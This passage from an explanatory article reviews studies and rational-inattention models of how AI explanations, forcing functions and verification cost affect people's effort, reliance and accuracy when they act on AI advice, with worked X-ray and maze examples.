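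In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer on large mazes, and overreliance on the AI was lower with the larger bonus. The mazes and displays were equally demanding for both bonuses, so the larger one presumably made people put in more effort. This result is consistent with the second study because load and effort are different things. Decisions improved when checking became less demanding, and also when people had a reason to work harder at it.

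The fifth study measured how much money people would give up to have the line. Its 76 participants chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and with an explanation for fewer. They valued the line about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because under the printed formula for adjusting the offers, someone who always chose the explanation would end with an offer of about 33 credits, when it should have fallen close to zero.

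Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions as increasing the effort it takes to simply accept the advice. A physician who has already had to make a diagnosis saves little effort by copying the program's. Forcing functions therefore make blind acceptance less attractive, and they can work together with easy checks, which make it easier to do something better.

Other evidence supports making advice easier to check. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and listed explanations designed for verification among the strategies that reduce overreliance on generative AI. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people saw only part of an AI's solution, which left them to work out the rest. They followed fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution and so had everything they needed to check the answer.

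In a real task, an explanation may not make an answer as easy to check as it does in a maze. People can see that a maze answer is wrong if its line crosses a wall, but they can't tell from an outline on an X-ray whether a diagnosis is right. Vasconcelos and her coauthors acknowledge that feature weights, for example, don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right. They also cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. That evidence would help them decide how much to trust the tool in general, but not which of its predictions to reject.

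### Does less effort mean less learning?

Even if an easy explanation improves today's decision, people might learn less from it. Buçinca and her coauthors cite a 2019 study of students by Deslauriers and colleagues. The students preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but they learned more from active lessons, which made them work. The study did not involve AI, and the active lessons changed what students did as well as how hard it was.

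Ghosh and her coauthors review more recent work on AI, including a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of people who use generative AI at work. Respondents with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This finding is a correlation between two self-reports, and it concerns effort during the work, not what people had learned by the end.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) compared ways to keep beginners mentally engaged with code written by AI. Guiding learners through the reasoning step by step before revealing the code was the most effective. These learners had to do more of the thinking, but they also received guidance, so the result doesn't show that effort alone helped.

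Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) instead used explanations that anticipate a person's likely misconception and contrast the AI's choice with it. According to Ghosh and her coauthors, such explanations can support longer-term learning without making immediate decisions less accurate. For example, a medical student who mistakes a rib's shadow for infection might learn more from having that mistake explained than from waiting 30 seconds.

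These studies suggest that people learn less when AI does the thinking they need to practice, but they give no reason to keep a display confusing. Moving an outline onto the original X-ray removes work that teaches students nothing about lungs, while giving them the diagnosis before they have looked may remove useful practice. The forcing and maze experiments measured decisions, not learning, so researchers would need to train people with different displays and test them later without the AI to find out how much learning is lost.

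### When the AI is more accurate than the person

Thinking harder can add errors if the AI is much more accurate than the person. In the carbohydrate experiment, the AI chose the right ingredient 75% of the time, and people with forcing functions did so 57% of the time. In the diabetes experiment, people were right 68% of the time after seeing advice that was right 77.5% of the time. In both experiments, people would have done better on average by copying the AI. Vasconcelos and her coauthors avoided this problem by making their AI about as accurate as their participants.

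In the carbohydrate results, forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing functions would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The 5-point figure comes from rounded averages, so the 79% threshold could easily be several points higher or lower.

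The reason is clearest when a person and an AI disagree about a question with two possible answers. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy when working alone. If their errors are independent, then

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)]

| Person's accuracy alone | AI's accuracy | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
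|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 60% | 95% | 93% |
| 90% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% |

A student who is right 60% of the time should rarely overrule a program that is right 95% of the time. If a forcing function makes the student more confident in their own first answer, most of the answers that change as a result will be wrong. But a specialist who is right 90% of the time should usually overrule a program that is right 75% of the time, so the same forcing function could help the specialist a lot.

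These figures assume that the person knows nothing about the case beyond the two answers. Good evidence about a particular case can justify overruling even a very accurate AI. For example, someone who could never solve a large maze can still see that a proposed path goes through a wall.

Buçinca and her coauthors propose using forcing functions only on the small share of decisions where they are likely to help, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is. For example, if a program is right on 95% of X-rays overall but only 60% of those it marks as uncertain, a physician could make an independent diagnosis for just the uncertain ones. This would save effort on the other X-rays, but it works only if the program marks the X-rays it is likely to get wrong. Otherwise, the physician would think hardest about X-rays that don't need it and accept errors on those the program didn't mark.

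## Why can lower effort go with better, equal or worse decisions?

An explanation may reduce the effort people put into a decision by giving them good evidence, or by making them more confident than the evidence justifies. Good evidence leaves them less to find out, so their decisions can be as accurate as before, or more accurate. If they are overconfident, they stop looking too soon, which can make their decisions worse. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, makes it possible to calculate how much effort people will make in each case and how often they will be right.

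The theory of rational inattention assumes that people can't process all the available information but can choose what to attend to (Mackowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt, *Rational Inattention*). They keep processing information as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth the extra effort. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) traces the theory to Sims (2003) and applies it to AI systems that offer several possible answers. A person using such a system might check only a few of the answers.

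The theory measures effort by how much uncertainty a person removes. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If there are two possible answers and the person gives one of them a probability of *q*, then

entropy = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A physician who thinks an infection is 50% likely has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two possible answers. At 88% the entropy is 0.37, and at 100% it is zero. Going from 50% to 88% therefore takes about 0.33 nats of effort.

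### A worked example

In this invented example, a physician gains 1 for a correct diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 0.5 for each nat of effort. The physician first thinks infection and health are equally likely, and can study the X-ray until reaching any level of confidence.

| Confidence on stopping | Effort (nats) | Expected gain from the diagnosis | Gain minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
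| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The physician does best to stop when about 88% sure of either answer, which is e²/(1 + e²), and not to look at all if already surer than that. Going from 88% to 95% takes more effort than the extra correct diagnoses are worth. If λ is the effort per nat of information, the general formula for the stopping point is e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)).

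Now an AI program classifies the X-ray as infected and outlines part of the lung. The table shows what happens if this changes the physician's belief before they study the image.

| Physician's belief that the patient is infected | Share of such patients who are infected | Effort (nats) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no AI) | 50% | 0.33 | 88% |
| 75% | 75% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% |
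| 95% | 75% | 0 | 75% |

When the physician's belief rightly moves to 75%, effort falls by about 40% because the physician has less uncertainty to remove. Accuracy stays the same because the physician still keeps looking until 88% sure. The physician overrules the program in about one case in six.

At 95%, the physician accepts the classification without looking. If 95% of such patients are infected, the physician makes the most accurate diagnoses in the table with no effort. If only 75% are, the diagnoses are the least accurate in the table, and the physician would have done better without the AI. The effort rating would be the same in both cases. Similarly, in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people found two recommendations equally easy to judge although one was wrong.

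Smaller errors in confidence also make decisions worse. A physician who is 85% confident when only 75% is justified still studies the X-ray, but not enough, and is right about 81% of the time instead of 88%.

The physician may have little reason to notice the problem. After subtracting effort, the physician gains 0.78 by correctly believing 75%, compared with 0.75 by wrongly believing 95% and not looking. The difference is only 0.03 because the saved effort makes up for most of the lost accuracy. Patients gain nothing from that saved effort, and their chance of a correct diagnosis falls by 13 percentage points.

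AI advice can also increase effort if it contradicts a firm belief. Suppose the physician is 90% sure a patient is healthy, and so wouldn't normally look further. A program that correctly classifies 90% of infected X-rays and 90% of healthy ones classifies this one as infected. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the two possibilities are now equally likely. The physician's effort rises from zero to 0.33 nats. On X-rays like this one, the physician would be right half the time by sticking with the first belief, and 88% of the time by looking further.

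### Making each step easier

So far, only the amount of processing has changed, while the cost per nat has stayed the same. The amount of processing corresponds to mental effort. The cost per nat is closer to cognitive load because it depends on how hard the X-ray and its display are to use. Moving an outline onto the original X-ray could lower the cost per nat without changing the physician's starting belief.

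If the effort needed per nat of information halves from 0.5 to 0.25, a physician who starts 50% sure will keep going until 98% sure instead of 88%. The physician processes more information, 0.60 nats instead of 0.33, because further steps are now worth the effort. Total effort barely changes, from 0.16 to 0.15. Lower load therefore improves decisions in this example, as the first assumption predicts, but the physician might report about the same effort, as people did with Senoner's heatmaps.

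A larger reward has a similar effect on accuracy. Doubling the reward for a correct diagnosis from 1 to 2 also moves the stopping point to 98%, but total effort rises. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance with larger bonuses, which fits this prediction.

### When AI advice adds effort

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses rational inattention to study AI advice without explanations. The model has two possible states, such as "infected" and "healthy." The AI's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete. One of its two outputs identifies the state with certainty, while the other makes one state more likely but leaves the person to investigate. Reading the output takes no effort.

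They proved that such advice never makes decisions less accurate overall but can increase some kinds of error, such as false positives. It can also make people work harder when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking.

The calculation below applies Boyacı and colleagues' formulas to invented numbers. Of every 100 X-rays, 20 show an infection. The program correctly clears 60 healthy patients and flags the other 40, half of whom are infected. Mental effort is set at 0.25 per nat of information for a physician with plenty of time and at 1 for a physician in a hurry.

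| Physician | Average effort without AI (nats) | Average effort with AI (nats) | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 0.41 | 0.24 | 98% | 99% |
| In a hurry | 0 | 0.04 | 80% | 89% |

Without the program, the physician with plenty of time would study every X-ray, so the program saves work by clearing 60 of them. The hurried physician stops studying an X-ray once 73% sure of the diagnosis. Without the program, this physician is already 80% sure that each patient is healthy, so doesn't look at any X-rays and misses all 20 infections. With the program, the physician is unsure enough about the 40 flagged patients to study their X-rays. The physician then misses only about five infections, but also diagnoses about five healthy patients as infected, which never happened without the program.

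The program improves the hurried physician's decisions by requiring more effort. A designer who judged the program only by effort would conclude that it had failed this physician, whose accuracy improved the most.

### When explanations add effort

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, extended the approach to explanations. In their main model, the AI is either high quality and always right, or low quality and no better than a coin flip. The person knows how likely each type is but not which type they are using. An explanation is a clue to the AI's quality, and the level of explainability is the probability that this clue is correct. The clue is worthless at 50%, and at 100% the person can be certain whether the AI is reliable.

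Applying the paper's formulas to a simple case shows its main results. The program is equally likely to be reliable or guessing, so its advice is right 75% of the time. The physician initially considers infection and health equally likely, and each nat incurs a penalty of 0.5. The last two columns show errors as a percentage of all decisions.

| Clue is correct | Average effort (nats) | Correct decisions | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
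|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.20 | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.17 | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.16 | 91.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 0.16 | 94.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

A clue that is correct 70% of the time makes the physician 85% sure of the program's answer if it suggests the program is good, and 65% sure if it suggests the program is bad. Both figures are below 88%, so the physician still studies every X-ray until reaching the usual stopping point. The explanation saves effort without changing accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

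A clue that is correct 90% of the time can make the physician 95% sure of the program's answer, which is enough to accept it without looking at the X-ray. These decisions are more accurate than the physician's usual 88%. When the clue suggests that the program is guessing, the physician relies more on the X-ray and accepts fewer wrong answers, but also rejects more right ones, because a program that is guessing is still right half the time.

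Better explanations can increase effort for people who have little time. If each nat of effort reduces the physician's payoff by 0.8, the physician stops working on a case once 78% sure. Without an explanation, the program's advice makes the physician 75% sure, so effort averages 0.03 nats. With a perfect explanation, the physician accepts a reliable program's answer immediately but starts 50% sure when the program is guessing. Average effort rises to 0.08 nats, and accuracy rises from 78% to 89%. *Beyond the Black Box* calls this a problem because the extra effort can arise when people are short of time, have a complex task and doubt the AI's quality, which is when they most need an explanation.

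Understanding an explanation takes no effort in the main model. Boyacı and colleagues add this effort in an extension. They illustrate how it can vary with the mazes from the verification cost experiments, where written directions take more effort to follow than a highlighted path. In the extension, people either process the whole explanation or ignore it. A more informative explanation takes more effort to process, so people may ignore it even though they would have used a less informative one. In the example where studying the X-ray costs 0.5 per nat, if processing the explanation costs 0.4 per nat, the physician will use a clue that is correct 90% of the time but ignore a perfect one. Replacing the 90% clue with the perfect one therefore lowers accuracy from 91.5% back to 88.1%.

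*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) goes further and assumes that using the AI's prediction itself takes effort. Predictions that remove more uncertainty take more effort to process, and people can ignore them and act on what they already believed.

Other models rank explained and unexplained AI differently. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) considers a person who can pay for one more piece of information before deciding. If the person can't interpret the AI's reasoning, that information may seem more valuable, so they put in more effort and decide more accurately. In theory, then, whether explanations improve accuracy depends on what they reveal and what else the person can find out.

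### How far real users differ

In Boyacı and colleagues' main models, people update their beliefs correctly. They know how often the AI is reliable and how far to trust each clue, so an explanation can't make them 95% sure when only 75% is justified. This rules out the harmful case in the worked example. The proof that AI advice never lowers accuracy is therefore not evidence that real people are safe from misleading explanations.

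*Human and Machine* includes an extension for people who mistrust the AI and adjust their beliefs less than its advice justifies. Accuracy still doesn't fall, but the formula calculates it from the person's own distorted beliefs. The extension doesn't cover people who give the advice too much weight.

The main model in *Beyond the Black Box* also leaves out people who would accept the AI's advice without looking at the case. In the example where the AI is right 75% of the time, this excludes anyone whose cost is above about 0.91 per nat. A further extension lets people accept one of the AI's two possible answers without looking, and the effects on accuracy and reliance keep the same direction. Someone who accepts either answer without looking, as an overloaded physician might, is still outside the model.

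Explanations in these models reveal only whether the AI is reliable, so the models may understate the benefit of explanations that also contain evidence about the case. The models also treat the AI as either perfect or guessing, which is a simplification because most real systems do well on some kinds of cases and badly on others.

Experiments suggest that people often trust AI too much or too little. *Attribution and Persuasion* cites evidence that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight, and that people gain only modestly from AI because they overestimate their own accuracy. A physician who is too sure of a first impression will make little effort and ignore good advice, so low effort can come with underreliance on AI as well as overreliance.

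Explanations can also be too convincing. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators review innovation proposals. The AI's recommendations persuaded evaluators to go against an expert panel's decisions and reject promising proposals. Recommendations with an explanation could lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. The worked example predicts this result when an explanation raises confidence too much, but the article doesn't report the evaluators' confidence or effort.

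People may also misjudge which information is worth the effort. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. In a secondary experiment, they undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to participants not thinking through what they would do in each possible case. Rational inattention requires this reasoning, since people can't weigh the benefit of information without considering how it might change their decision.

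Even outside AI, there was little direct evidence for the theory's central premise. Giacomini, Gaglianone and colleagues note in *Incentive-Driven Inattention* that researchers usually can't observe how people choose what to attend to, so they studied professional inflation forecasters, who choose which days to update their forecasts. Forecasters make this choice repeatedly as part of their job, so they may weigh effort against benefit better than somebody seeing an AI explanation for the first time.

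*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that the value of an explanation depends partly on how people depart from using information rationally. Experimenters could measure this by asking participants how likely the AI is to be right, before and after they see the explanation, and comparing their answers with how often the AI is right in such cases. If the estimates become more accurate as effort falls, the explanation has given people evidence about whether the AI is right. But if people put in less effort because they now overestimate the AI's chance of being right, the explanation has only led them to stop checking.
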